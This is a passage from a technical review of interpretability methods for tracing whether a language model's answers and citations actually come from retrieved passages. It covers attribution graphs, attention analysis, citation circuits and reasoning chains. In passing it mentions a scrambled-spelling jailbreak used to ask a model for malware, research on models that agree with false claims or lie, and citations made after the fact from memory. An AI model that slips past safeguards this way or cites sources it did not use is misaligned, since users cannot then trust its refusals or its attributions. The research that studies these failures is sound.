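To compare longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, then multiply the scaled edges along each path. In the example, "say Kampala" receives 0.6 of its input from the passage and 0.3 from recall. If it supplies 0.8 of the input to the logit, the two paths score 0.48 and 0.24. If the calculation uses absolute values, a path that makes "Kampala" less likely also gets a positive score, so researchers have to check the signs of the original edges separately.

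The scores may also understate the role of memory. Error nodes come from imperfect copies of MLP layers, and in several patching experiments these layers mattered more for recalled answers than for copied ones. If the same is true of the model under study, more of the path from memory than of the path from the passage will end in error nodes. A strong path from the passage therefore doesn't rule out a large contribution from memory.

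### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes a copy of the model, so researchers test its predictions by changing activations in the original, much as in activation patching. In the Uganda example, they could suppress the "Kampala" feature in the passage and check whether the "say Kampala" feature and the logit fall as predicted.

Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the feature pairs identically. They also made the same changes in the copy and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for short paths than for long ones.

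The tests of particular paths were fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed several related features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. They also kept the attention shares fixed, so the tests could not detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) let attention change during their interventions. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". An Anthropic companion paper on the "biology" of Claude 3.5 Haiku had used the same example to study two-step recall, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The prompt contains no passage with the answer, so the model has to answer from memory, similar to the memory path in the Uganda example.

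Birardi and Paulo grouped the features in each graph by how they responded to related prompts. They then suppressed the groups for one state's city, name or capital and amplified the corresponding groups for another state. Across 2,450 pairs of states, the model switched to the second state's capital in 72.8 percent of cases. Changing a matched number of random features produced the switch in 0.7 percent. Changing the features with the most influence in the graph, without regard to their meaning, produced it in 4.2 percent, so a high influence score alone was a poor guide to which features to change.

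The method worked about as well for book authors (77.8 percent) but much less well for company founders (41.7 percent) and painters (18.9 percent). These rates count the best of seven combinations for each pair, with features amplified by a factor of 20 by default. The random features went through the same search, so the search can't explain the difference. But the results show what the features can do when strongly amplified, which may be more than they do in an ordinary run.

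### Features that the graph leaves out

Error nodes sometimes hide the important part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although preventing a feature from activating can affect the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress others that lead the model to say it can't answer. A retrieved passage might similarly suppress a tendency to decline, while the answer comes from memory. The graph would show the recall but could miss how the passage made it possible. Ameisen and colleagues look for relevant inactive features by comparing two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about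 the invented "Michael Batkin", and including features active in either.

Comparing the graphs for the true and false Uganda passages would also be difficult, because "say Kampala" might be several features, each active in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Researchers usually combine related features by hand, which takes time and may lose information.

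### Why did the head attend to the passage?

For cited passages, the most important limitation is that attribution graphs freeze attention. In the worked example, the head gave "Kampala" 0.6 of its attention, and the calculation used that number without explaining it. The edge would be the same whether the head attended to "Kampala" because the passage names it as the capital or because the model's memory associates it with Uganda.

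Ameisen and colleagues give an example of the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not that the model found the name because it followed "Aunt".

A multiple-choice question about when World War II ended shows a more serious problem. The model chooses option B, 1945, and the graph traces "B" to the letter B in the question. The model must have distinguished 1945 from the other two dates, but the graph omits that step because it affected the answer through attention.

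The same could happen with a citation. The model may take the word "Kampala" from the passage but rely on memory to attend to that word. The graph would then correctly trace the word to the passage but omit the role of memory in selecting it.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to include the reasons for a head's attention. The query and key that a head compares both come from the residual stream, which can be written approximately as a sum of features. The head's score for a position can therefore be divided among pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key:

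score = sum over all pairs of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × strength of their match) + terms for biases and errors

For example, a "Uganda" feature with an activation of 2 at the last position might match a "city in Uganda" feature with an activation of 3 at "Kampala". If the strength of the match is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to an edge, so researchers can see which heads carried information from the word and which features made those heads attend to it.

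In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had used information from "Aunt" to mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. When Kamath and colleagues removed this marking from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads, apparently because other heads compensated.

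The order of words in the passage affects what this method could show. In "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the vector at "Kampala" can't contain anything from the words after it. If the question also comes after the name, a match with "city in Uganda" must depend on what the model learned about Kampala in training. In "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", earlier heads could pass "capital of Uganda" to the name, as they passed "aunt" to "Sally". But information from training could activate the same feature, because Kampala really is the capital. Replacing the name with "Gulu" would help separate these explanations.

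The later analysis also found the missing step in the multiple-choice example. Some heads attended to features that marked an answer as correct, and moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. These heads generally attended to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the prompt asked for a choice.

Other heads compared statements with facts the model had learned. When Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads responded to the match between "yellow" and "banana". When they asked about "red" instead, a different group responded to the mismatch. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

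If heads like these also operate on retrieved passages, memory could make a model attend more to true statements than to false ones. The model might then read "Kampala" from the true passage partly because it already knows the fact, and pay less attention to "Gulu" in the false one. In that case, a test with the false passage would not show how the model had used the true one. Kamath and colleagues used short prompts without retrieved passages, so this possibility still needs testing.

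Their method explains a head's score for each position, but the share of attention a position finally gets also depends on the scores of the other positions. The head may attend to "Kampala" mainly because nothing else in the prompt scores highly. The researchers can inspect the other positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left the effect of word position for later work.

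To identify the contribution of each attention head, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. These networks express the residual stream at each layer as a small number of features but don't imitate the MLP layers. Effects through the MLP layers are therefore no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt. Error nodes also remain, and in the multiple-choice example they prevented the researchers from fully tracing how the model recognized 1945 as correct, which is the part that depends most on memory.

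*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, February 2026) still describes a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token. It proposes splitting the space in which queries and keys interact into a few components that people can interpret. A head attends strongly when the features of a query and a key line up in one of these components.

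### Graphs of correct and incorrect answers

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, applied attribution graphs to answers based on retrieved passages. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three datasets that require combining facts from several passages. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each dataset.

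Their graphs use transcoders and frozen attention but combine all the features at each token into one node. They compared the graphs' overall shape using six measures:

| Measure | What it describes | Correct answers, compared with incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | Number of successive steps | Longer |
| Average degree | Number of edges per node | Higher |
| Density | Share of possible edges that are present | Higher |
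| Disconnected triads | Sets of three nodes with no edges between them | Fewer |
| Branching triads | Sets in which two nodes feed into a third | More |
| Maximum PageRank | Concentration of influence in one node | Lower |

Correct answers had deeper and more connected graphs, with influence spread more widely. A larger share of their active features was in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect answers relied more on early layers. Qwen3-8B's graphs showed similar differences in shape.

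Guo and colleagues then studied 667 MuSiQue questions whose passages included both useful and distracting information. When the model answered correctly, more influence passed between the words of the question, especially in the early layers. When it answered incorrectly, more passed from the question to answer words that matched the passages. They conclude that the model often fails because it relies on superficially relevant text before it has processed the question properly.

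They also trained a neural network to recognize incorrect answers from the graphs, using 250 correct and 250 incorrect answers from each dataset for training and validation, and the same number for testing. The detector improved accuracy by 11.53 percent on average over the three datasets, compared with asking Llama whether its own answer was right. This result is useful, but self-judgment is a limited baseline. The comparison doesn't show whether a simpler detector that reads the model's activations directly would do as well.

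Finally, Guo and colleagues changed the model's attention while it answered the 667 questions. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent, a net gain of about 34 correct answers. For example, when asked which character the singer Tim McGraw plays in the film *Country Strong*, the model had named McGraw himself. After the change, it correctly named James Canter.

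The improvement shows that the changes to attention affected the answers. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because the researchers tested the changes on the same questions where they had found the pattern. They also report no comparison with equally large changes to other attention weights. In addition, the graphs that led them to try these changes were computed with attention held fixed.

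The study compares correct answers with incorrect ones, although Guo and colleagues call them "faithful" and "unfaithful" when they describe the detector. It therefore does not show how to recognize a cited passage that the model used. An answer of "Gulu" copied from the false Uganda passage would count as incorrect even though the passage caused it, while "Kampala" would count as correct even if the model recalled it without using the true passage. In the questions with mixed passages, the incorrect answers showed more influence on words matching the passages. A detector for faithful citations would have to learn from answers that are equally correct but differ in whether the passage contributed to them.

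### Prompt length and newer tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs for many open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library and a website for exploring the graphs. The announcement describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

Attribution graphs take more computation as prompts get longer, and retrieved passages make prompts long. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used graphs from Gemma-2-2B to look for errors in computer code. They skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, kept at most 8,192 features per graph, and named the computation required as the method's main limitation. A single 100-word passage usually has about 600 characters, so a typical RAG prompt would be several times longer than their limit. Guo and colleagues built graphs for longer prompts on a larger model,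 but they combined the features at each token, which hides what the individual features represent.

The graphs are also hard to read. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the short prompt about Dallas had 1,182 features even after they removed the less influential ones. They cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret one graph by hand. Their automatic method placed 458 of the features in eight groups, which carried 53 percent of the influence from the prompt to the output. A published version labeled by hand used 21 features, which carried 30 percent. The automatic groups could be used to change the model's answer from another state's capital to Austin for 40 of 49 states, and the hand-labeled groups for 38.

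Yang and colleagues have extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, which answers questions about images as well as text. They intervened on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so these tests don't establish that the original model works the same way.

Each of these graphs explains a single output token, so an answer of several tokens needs several graphs. A graph for "Kampala", for example, doesn't explain why the model then produced a citation marker.

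## Is the citation produced by the same computation as the answer?

A model that copies "Kampala" from the passage may still produce its citation marker by a different computation, such as matching the name "Uganda" in the passage and the question. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to look for such a computation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They concluded that citation relies heavily on matching names and may be computed separately from the answer. Their evidence for name matching is fairly good, but their evidence for separation is weaker because they traced how the model cites and not how it answers.

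### From matching names to citing

Their questions come from PopQA, a collection of short questions about single facts. For each question, the names in the irrelevant passage, which they call the distractor, have the same number of tokens as those in the relevant passage. "Lusaka is the capital of Zambia" could be the distractor for the Uganda question. They copied activations between the two runs and scored each patch by its effect on the model's preference for " [" over a period. For this analysis, they kept only questions that shared one sentence pattern and for which the model clearly preferred the bracket when given the relevant passage and the period when given the distractor.

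Van Dort and Heuss describe a process that begins in layer 0, where the MLP enriches the vector at "Uganda" in the passage. The model then passes this information to the second "Uganda", in the question. The question has the same words in both runs, but swapping the activation at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation. They infer that the activation carries a flag marking Uganda as a name that the document has mentioned.

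Many attention heads and MLP layers between layers 10 and 20 each contribute moderately to the citation behavior. Corrupting one of them, head 8 in layer 15 (L15H8), removed more than 60 percent of the behavior, but restoring a single head in the distractor run typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent. This pattern is expected if several conditions must all hold before the model cites. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the middle layers check such conditions, but have not identified what each head checks.

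The model chooses between the bracket and the period at the last token of the answer. Late components, such as the MLP layer in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 24, raise the score of the bracket relative to the period. The logit difference can't show whether they promote a citation or merely delay the end of the sentence.

### Turning citation up and down

Van Dort and Heuss then multiplied the outputs of the important components by a constant factor to see whether this would correct citation errors. They tested the same components, without further tuning, on 6,808 multi-document questions from HotpotQA. For these questions, a strictly correct citation names all the required documents and no others.

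| Test | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed citations, PopQA | 1.2 | More than 90% induced |
| Spurious citations, PopQA | 0.6 | 9 of 13 suppressed |
| Strictly correct citations, HotpotQA | 1.2 | Rate rose from 0.001 to 0.024 |
| Correct answer and strictly correct citation, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 4 questions rose to 124 |

The PopQA results confirm that these components affect whether the model cites, but they do not show that the intervention made citations more faithful. Inducing the missed citations had a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct, so there is no sign that the model relied more on the passages. Across the full PopQA set, amplifying the components led the model to cite more relevant passages but also slightly more irrelevant ones, and weakening them reduced both, so the components seem to control a general tendency to cite. An amplification factor of 1.1 gave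 the best balance between relevant and irrelevant citations.

The improvement on HotpotQA is large in relative terms, but fewer than 3 percent of the citations were strictly correct even then. Some failed because of their format, such as when the model wrote "from Document 1" instead of using a marker. Amplifying these components also raised the share of responses containing the correct answer from 0.55 to 0.64, which is surprising if they only handle citations. They may also help the model read the documents, or the intervention may have changed the wording or length of the responses so that more of them contained the expected string.

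### Does citing run in parallel with answering?

Van Dort and Heuss argue that a model can generate a citation through a separate process, parallel to the one that computes the answer. They reason that if a citation depended on having used the document, the model's representation of the answer should be critical to the decision to cite. In their patching results, the representation at the answer token was not among the most decisive influences on that decision.

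This inference is hard to assess, partly because the marker comes immediately after the answer. The paper reports a cluster of effects at the last token of the answer, and describes a correct answer token as necessary for the citation. But the model also predicts the bracket or the period from that token, so patching its final vector must restore the whole difference. The finding therefore has to concern earlier layers, before information about the citation has accumulated at that position.

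Even in those layers, the effect can be weak when the citation depends on the answer. Suppose the model answers "Kampala" in both runs, using its memory when the passage is about Zambia. It might then determine whether to cite the passage by comparing "Kampala" in its reply with the names in the passage. Only the passage differs between the runs, so swapping the early activation at "Kampala" in the reply would change little, even though the comparison uses that word.

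The activations that show where the answer came from may also be at the preceding word, "is", where the model selects "Kampala". Testing whether the marker depends on them would require altering the components that select the answer. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they did not map the answer circuit, and that their method located components but not the paths between them. L15H8 might belong to both circuits.

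### Separating the name from the fact

Another difficulty is that the distractors appear to change the country and the capital together. A patched component may therefore carry either the name "Uganda" or the stated capital, as with the answer.

The patch in layer 0 partly separates these explanations. It restores information at the country's position in the passage, while the city's position still holds "Lusaka". If this brings the citation back, the matching country contributes something to the citation even though the passage names the wrong city. Van Dort and Heuss give no comparable role to the capital's name in the passage. The activation at "Uganda" in the question is less conclusive. That word comes after the whole passage, so its vector could equally record that the passage answers the question or that the name has appeared before.

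A cleaner test would vary the country and the capital independently. The reply would be fixed as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" in every run, and the researcher would measure the preference for a citation after it. Three simple hypotheses predict different results:

| Passage | Match on the country | Match on the answer word | Match on the stated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | Cite | Cite | Cite |
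| Gulu is the capital of Uganda. | Cite | Don't cite | Don't cite |
| Kampala is the capital of Zambia. | Don't cite | Cite | Don't cite |
| Lusaka is the capital of Zambia. | Don't cite | Don't cite | Don't cite |

The original comparison used only the kinds of passage in the top and bottom rows, for which all three hypotheses make the same prediction. A real model may well combine the three mechanisms, and the logit differences would then show how much each match contributes. Behavioral evidence already suggests some matching on surface wording, since four planted words drew roughly one citation in seven in Khan and Bhuyan's Wikipedia-based tests.

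Even clear evidence that the citation depends on the fact stated in the passage would not show that the passage caused the answer. A model could answer from memory, check the passage, and cite it only if it states the same fact. This would be more careful than matching names, but the citation would still be post-rationalized.

### Mapping both circuits on the same prompts

Van Dort and Heuss recommend mapping the answer circuit and the citation circuit and comparing them. Such an experiment could proceed as follows:

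1. Fix the reply in both the clean and corrupted prompts, so that one run gives both measurements. At "is", record the logit of "Kampala" minus the logit of "Gulu". At "Kampala", record the logit of " [" minus the logit of the period.
2. Patch each component in turn and record its effect on both logit differences.
3. Select the components with the largest effects on each measurement, and calculate how far the two sets overlap.
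4. Disable components that belong to only one set, and see whether the other measurement changes.

Choosing prompts for this test is difficult because patching can trace an output only if it differs between the two prompts, and a swap may change only the answer or only the citation marker. Replacing "Kampala" with "Gulu" in the passage should change the preferred answer, but if the model cites whenever the country matches, the marker will hardly change. Replacing the passage with one about Zambia changes the marker, but the model may still answer "Kampala" from memory.

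Testing with invented facts would prevent the model from answering from memory. If the prompt asks for the capital of a fictional country, the model can answer correctly only when the passage supplies the name, so replacing the passage with an irrelevant one should remove both the correct answer and the citation. The researcher would then have to repeat the test with familiar facts, because the model may use different components when it already knows the answer.

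The overlap also needs to be compared with what chance would produce. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads involved in agreeing with a user's false claim with those involved in lying, taking the top √*N* of a model's *N* heads for each task. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so each list would contain 32, and two random lists would share on average 32 × 32 / 1,024 = 1 head. If the lists for answering and citing shared 12 heads, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The paper also compares its lists with random ones that keep the same distribution over layers, since important heads may be concentrated in a few layers.

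However, circuits for unrelated tasks also share many components, so overlap above chance is not enough to show that the citation and the answer come from the same computation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, from five models. With one common extraction method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks did.

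An overlap of 0.5 between answering and citing would therefore be unremarkable. The researcher would need to compare it with the overlap between citing and a task such as addition, using the same extraction method for every circuit. The method matters because when Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the resulting circuits had a similarity of only 0.23.

Much of the overlap between circuits for different tasks comes from MLP layers. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), every circuit included all the MLP layers, and removing the parts common to all circuits reduced each one to half its size or less. A comparison of answering and citing should exclude such common parts. Another option is to compare the connections between components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that these overlap much less between tasks,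 with similarities often between 0.05 and 0.15, so a high similarity between answering and citing would be more informative.

Comparing individual MLP neurons instead of whole layers would be more specific but less stable. Li and Subramani found that disabling the neurons used for one task damaged performance on that task far more than disabling the neurons used for another. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for any one example. So a map built from many questions might miss most of the neurons that mattered for the citation of Kampala.

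*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that a head reused in two tasks may produce different outputs in each, so a shared head does not establish a shared computation. In this experiment, the same head could copy a city's name at "is" and compare country names one token later. The extent of sharing also varies between models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that two tasks shared five of their top ten heads in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL.

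### Overlap and dependence

Disabling components answers this question more directly than counting shared ones, because two circuits can share no components even when one depends on the other. For example, one set of heads might copy "Kampala" from the passage and leave a trace of the copying, which another set then uses to choose the citation marker. Circuits can also share components without either depending on the other's result.

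Li and Subramani divide each pair of circuits into components found in both and components found in only one. Applied here, with the reply held fixed, the division gives these predictions:

| Components disabled | If the marker depends on how the answer arose | If citing runs in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Answer circuit only | Both logit differences fall | Only the answer's falls |
| Citation circuit only | Only the marker's falls | Only the marker's falls |
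| Shared components | Both fall | Both fall |

Only the top row distinguishes the hypotheses. The researcher should intervene only at "is", where the model selects the answer, because the same heads may have other functions at later positions. As a control, the researcher should also disable an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same types. If the marker's score falls much more than in the control, even though "Kampala" is still in the reply, the decision to cite depends on the computation that selected the word. If only the answer's score falls, the result favors parallel processes, at least for the components the researcher has found.

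### Comparing causes with Causal Faithfulness

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) introduces Causal Faithfulness, a measure that compares the causes of a model's answer with the causes of the explanation it gives afterwards. Using it does not require deciding which components belong to a circuit.

They begin by replacing words in the question so that the correct answer changes. In one example, the model has to judge whether a sentence about a room with blue curtains implies that the curtains are red, and the edit changes "blue" to "red". They then patch each token position and layer in turn and record how much the probability of the original answer rises. This gives a table of effects, *C*ₐ. They make another table, *C*ₑ, for the explanation, averaging the effects over its tokens. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

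Causal Faithfulness = (*C*ₐ · *C*ₑ) / (‖*C*ₐ‖ ‖*C*ₑ‖)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and the bars mean the length of a table treated as one long vector. A score of 1 means the effects have the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

Yeo and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on three sets of reasoning questions. In all nine comparisons, the version trained to follow instructions had a higher Causal Faithfulness score than the basic version. The highest score was 0.51, so even in that case the two patterns differed considerably. The researchers had no independent record of which explanations were faithful, and other measures sometimes gave very different results. On commonsense questions, the instruction-trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters had similar Causal Faithfulness scores of 0.39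 and 0.37, but they scored 0.89 and 0.15 on a related measure based on how much each input token contributes to the output.

To adapt the measure to citations, a researcher would replace the explanation with the citation marker. Suppose patching three words has these effects, with the layers combined for simplicity:

| Word restored | Effect on the answer | Effect on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| "Kampala" in the passage | 0.6 | 0.1 |
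| "Uganda" in the passage | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "Uganda" in the question | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.16, and each column has a squared length of 0.41. The similarity is 0.16 / 0.41, or about 0.39. This low score would suggest that the answer depends mainly on the stated city while the marker depends mainly on the country.

Cosine similarity ignores the size of the effects. That makes sense for comparing an answer with a long explanation, but it is risky here. If the effects on the answer were 0.01, 0.06 and 0.02, they would match the marker's pattern perfectly and the score would be 1, even though the passage had barely affected the answer. A citation measure would have to report the size of the passage's effect separately.

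The answer's own position is also awkward to include. Restoring an activation at "Kampala" in the reply can affect the marker but not the choice of "Kampala", because the model has already made that choice. Counting the missing effects as zero would lower the similarity for every citation, but leaving the position out would ignore one way the answer could affect the marker. Two separate processes that use the same words could also produce a high score, because the measure compares their causes without testing whether one process depends on the other.

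The measure also has the practical limits of exact patching. For example, each replacement must be the same length as the text it replaces, and every combination of position and layer needs a separate run. Five 100-word passages have about 650 tokens, so a model with 32 layers would need roughly 20,800 runs for one prompt.

### Good answers with missing citations

A model may also use a document without citing it. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) defines citation failure as a valid answer with incomplete citations, and distinguishes it from response failure, where the answer itself is wrong. In the paper's example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model gives this date without citing the first document, its answer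 is correct but its citations are incomplete.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions whose required documents they knew in advance. They then calculated what share of those documents each model cited, counting only questions it had answered correctly:

| Dataset | Evidence required | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | One document that states the answer | 99.6% | 100% |
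| BoolQ-M | One document that implies "yes" or "no" | 99.3% | 100% |
| MuSiQue | A chain of facts from several documents | 54.3% | 87.0% |
| NeoQA | Several invented news articles | 61.6% | 93.8% |

On the chains of facts, models cited the document containing the final answer much more often than the documents needed for earlier steps. NeoQA's news is invented, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. If it answers correctly without citing every document it needs, it must have used some that it did not cite, unless it guessed or took a shortcut on the multiple-choice question. This is hard to explain if every citation records what went into the answer, but easier if the model looks for a passage that resembles the finished answer.

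However, simple word matching can't explain all the results. On BoolQ-M, where the answer is only "yes" or "no", a search method that matches words found the right document 68.3 percent of the time, even when its query included both the question and the correct answer. Most of the models with more than three billion parameters cited the right document almost every time.

Buchmann and Gurevych also selected citations using the model's attention to the documents. On two datasets of long documents, one such method produced supported citations more often than the models' own markers did, by at least 5 percentage points for each of the six models tested. Attention therefore contains information about supporting documents that the markers don't fully reflect. But averaged over the four datasets in the table, the markers of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were more complete than the attention-based citations.

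### Unsupported citations and unused passages

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, used internal measurements to detect another kind of error, in which the cited document does not support the statement. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write reports from up to 15 documents. At the digit inside each citation marker, they calculated four scores:

| Score | What it measures |
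|---|---|
| Contextual Alignment | Cosine similarity between the digit's final vector and an attention-weighted average of the documents' final vectors |
| Beginning-of-Sentence Attention | Share of a head's attention that goes to the first token of the prompt |
| Parametric Force | Length of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream |
| Pathway Alignment | Cosine similarity between the attention output and the MLP output in the same layer |

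The names partly reflect how Dassen and colleagues interpret the scores. They treat the first token as where the model combines information, and a large MLP output as a sign that it is relying heavily on memory. But an MLP layer also transforms information that attention has brought from the documents, so a large output doesn't necessarily mean that the model recalled a fact.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged whether each cited document supported its statement, and showed substantial agreement with human assessors on a sample of 100. Dassen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the four scores. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.715 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.737 for the 8-billion-parameter model. With the same type of classifier, scores from an earlier method, ReDeEP, reached 0.668 and 0.536. The widely quoted improvement of 37.5 percent is the gain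 over ReDeEP on the 8-billion-parameter model. Perplexity, a simple measure based on the probability the model assigns to its own text, reached 0.670 on that model, so the gain over perplexity is modest. Only a third of the citations that the best classifier flagged on the 8-billion-parameter model were unsupported.

Correct citations had higher Parametric Force and more attention to the first token in both models. Dassen and colleagues take this as evidence that memory helps the model cite correctly by corroborating the documents. They also argue that the larger model cites differently, with attention and MLP layers contributing distinct information instead of reinforcing each other. That claim is based mainly on one of three classifiers, but with the other two, Pathway Alignment was higher for correct citations in the larger model, as in the smaller one.

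FACTUM was trained to detect whether a cited passage supports the answer, so it can't be expected to detect whether the model used the passage. If the model answers "Kampala" from memory and cites the true passage, the training labels count the citation as correct, and a classifier that flagged it as an error would lose accuracy. If high Parametric Force does indicate recall, FACTUM may rate a citation as more trustworthy when the model relied on memory.

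## What changes when the model reasons in writing first?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the input the model uses to produce the answer. A cited passage can therefore affect the answer directly, when attention heads at the answer read the passage, or indirectly, by changing the chain of thought.

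Suppose the prompt contains the true Uganda passage, and the model writes in its reasoning that the passage gives Kampala as the capital. It then answers "Kampala" and cites the passage. If a researcher blocks the answer from attending to the passage, the model will almost certainly still answer "Kampala", because its attention heads can copy the name from the reasoning. The knockout therefore can't distinguish whether the model first took the name from the passage or recalled it from memory and merely credited the passage.

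The same problem applies to the citation marker. If the reasoning mentions "passage 1", the model can copy the number from there, so blocking the marker's attention to the passage reveals little about whether the passage caused the citation.

### Holding the reasoning fixed

The reasoning is a mediator, like the attention head in the earlier patching example, except that it consists of words. Let Y(*passage*, *reasoning*) be the logit difference between "Kampala" and "Gulu" at the final answer. K and G are the passages naming Kampala and Gulu, and R(K) and R(G) are the reasoning that the model writes after reading each. Then

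- total effect = Y(K, R(K)) − Y(G, R(G))
- effect with the reasoning held fixed = Y(K, R(K)) − Y(G, R(K))
- effect through the reasoning = Y(G, R(K)) − Y(G, R(G))

Suppose Y(K, R(K)) is 9, Y(G, R(K)) is 8 and Y(G, R(G)) is −7. Changing the passage reverses the answer, with a total effect of 16, of which 15 passes through the reasoning. If the reasoning is held fixed at R(K), changing the passage has an effect of only 1.

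When a researcher changes "Kampala" to "Gulu" in the passage but keeps the written reasoning the same, the activations at the reasoning words still change, because the model computes them partly by attending to the passage. The activations at the word "Kampala" in the reasoning may then carry information about Gulu. To isolate the passage's direct effect on the answer, the researcher also has to restore the activations at the reasoning positions from the original run.

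Methods that score passages face a similar choice of whether to count the reasoning as part of the response. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much masking words in the context changes the probability of a fixed response, and gives each word a positive or negative score. If the response includes the reasoning, masking the passage can lower the probability of the sentence that first names Kampala. If the response includes only the final answer, the reasoning stays in the context and can hide the passage's contribution.

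*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. Methods that trace an answer back only a few steps attribute it mostly to intermediate reasoning words and too little to the evidence behind them. AT2 can attribute an answer to earlier thoughts as well as to passages, but it would need a further step to trace those thoughts to their sources.

### A test for each link

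| Link | What to change | What to keep | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage to reasoning sentence | "Kampala" to "Gulu" in the passage | The question and any earlier reasoning | The logit difference where the sentence names the capital |
| Reasoning sentence to answer | "Kampala" to "Gulu" in the sentence, or block attention to it | The passage and the other reasoning | The logit difference at the answer |
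| Passage to answer, with the reasoning fixed | "Kampala" to "Gulu" in the passage | The words of the reasoning and, in a stricter test, their activations | The logit difference at the answer |

Overdetermination, which limited the earlier tests at the answer, now arises at the sentence where "Kampala" first appears.

One test checks whether the passage affects a sentence, and the other checks whether that sentence affects the answer. Both have to follow the same piece of information, here the name of the city. Otherwise, both could come out positive even if the passage was responsible only for the words "according to the passage", while the name came from memory and determined the answer.

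In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three distilled DeepSeek R1 models, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1. Using activation patching, they found that perturbing key reasoning tokens could reliably change the final answer. This shows that written reasoning can affect the answer, but not where the content of that reasoning came from.

### Suppressing one sentence at a time

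In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the links between individual sentences of reasoning. They chose 10 difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, giving 20 reasoning texts that averaged 144 sentences each.

In one experiment, researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence of the model's reasoning, in every layer and head, while leaving the text unchanged. They then measured how much the model's predictions for each later token changed, and averaged the changes over each later sentence. This estimates the blocked sentence's direct effect on each later one. If the same information appears elsewhere in the reasoning, the model can still use it from there.

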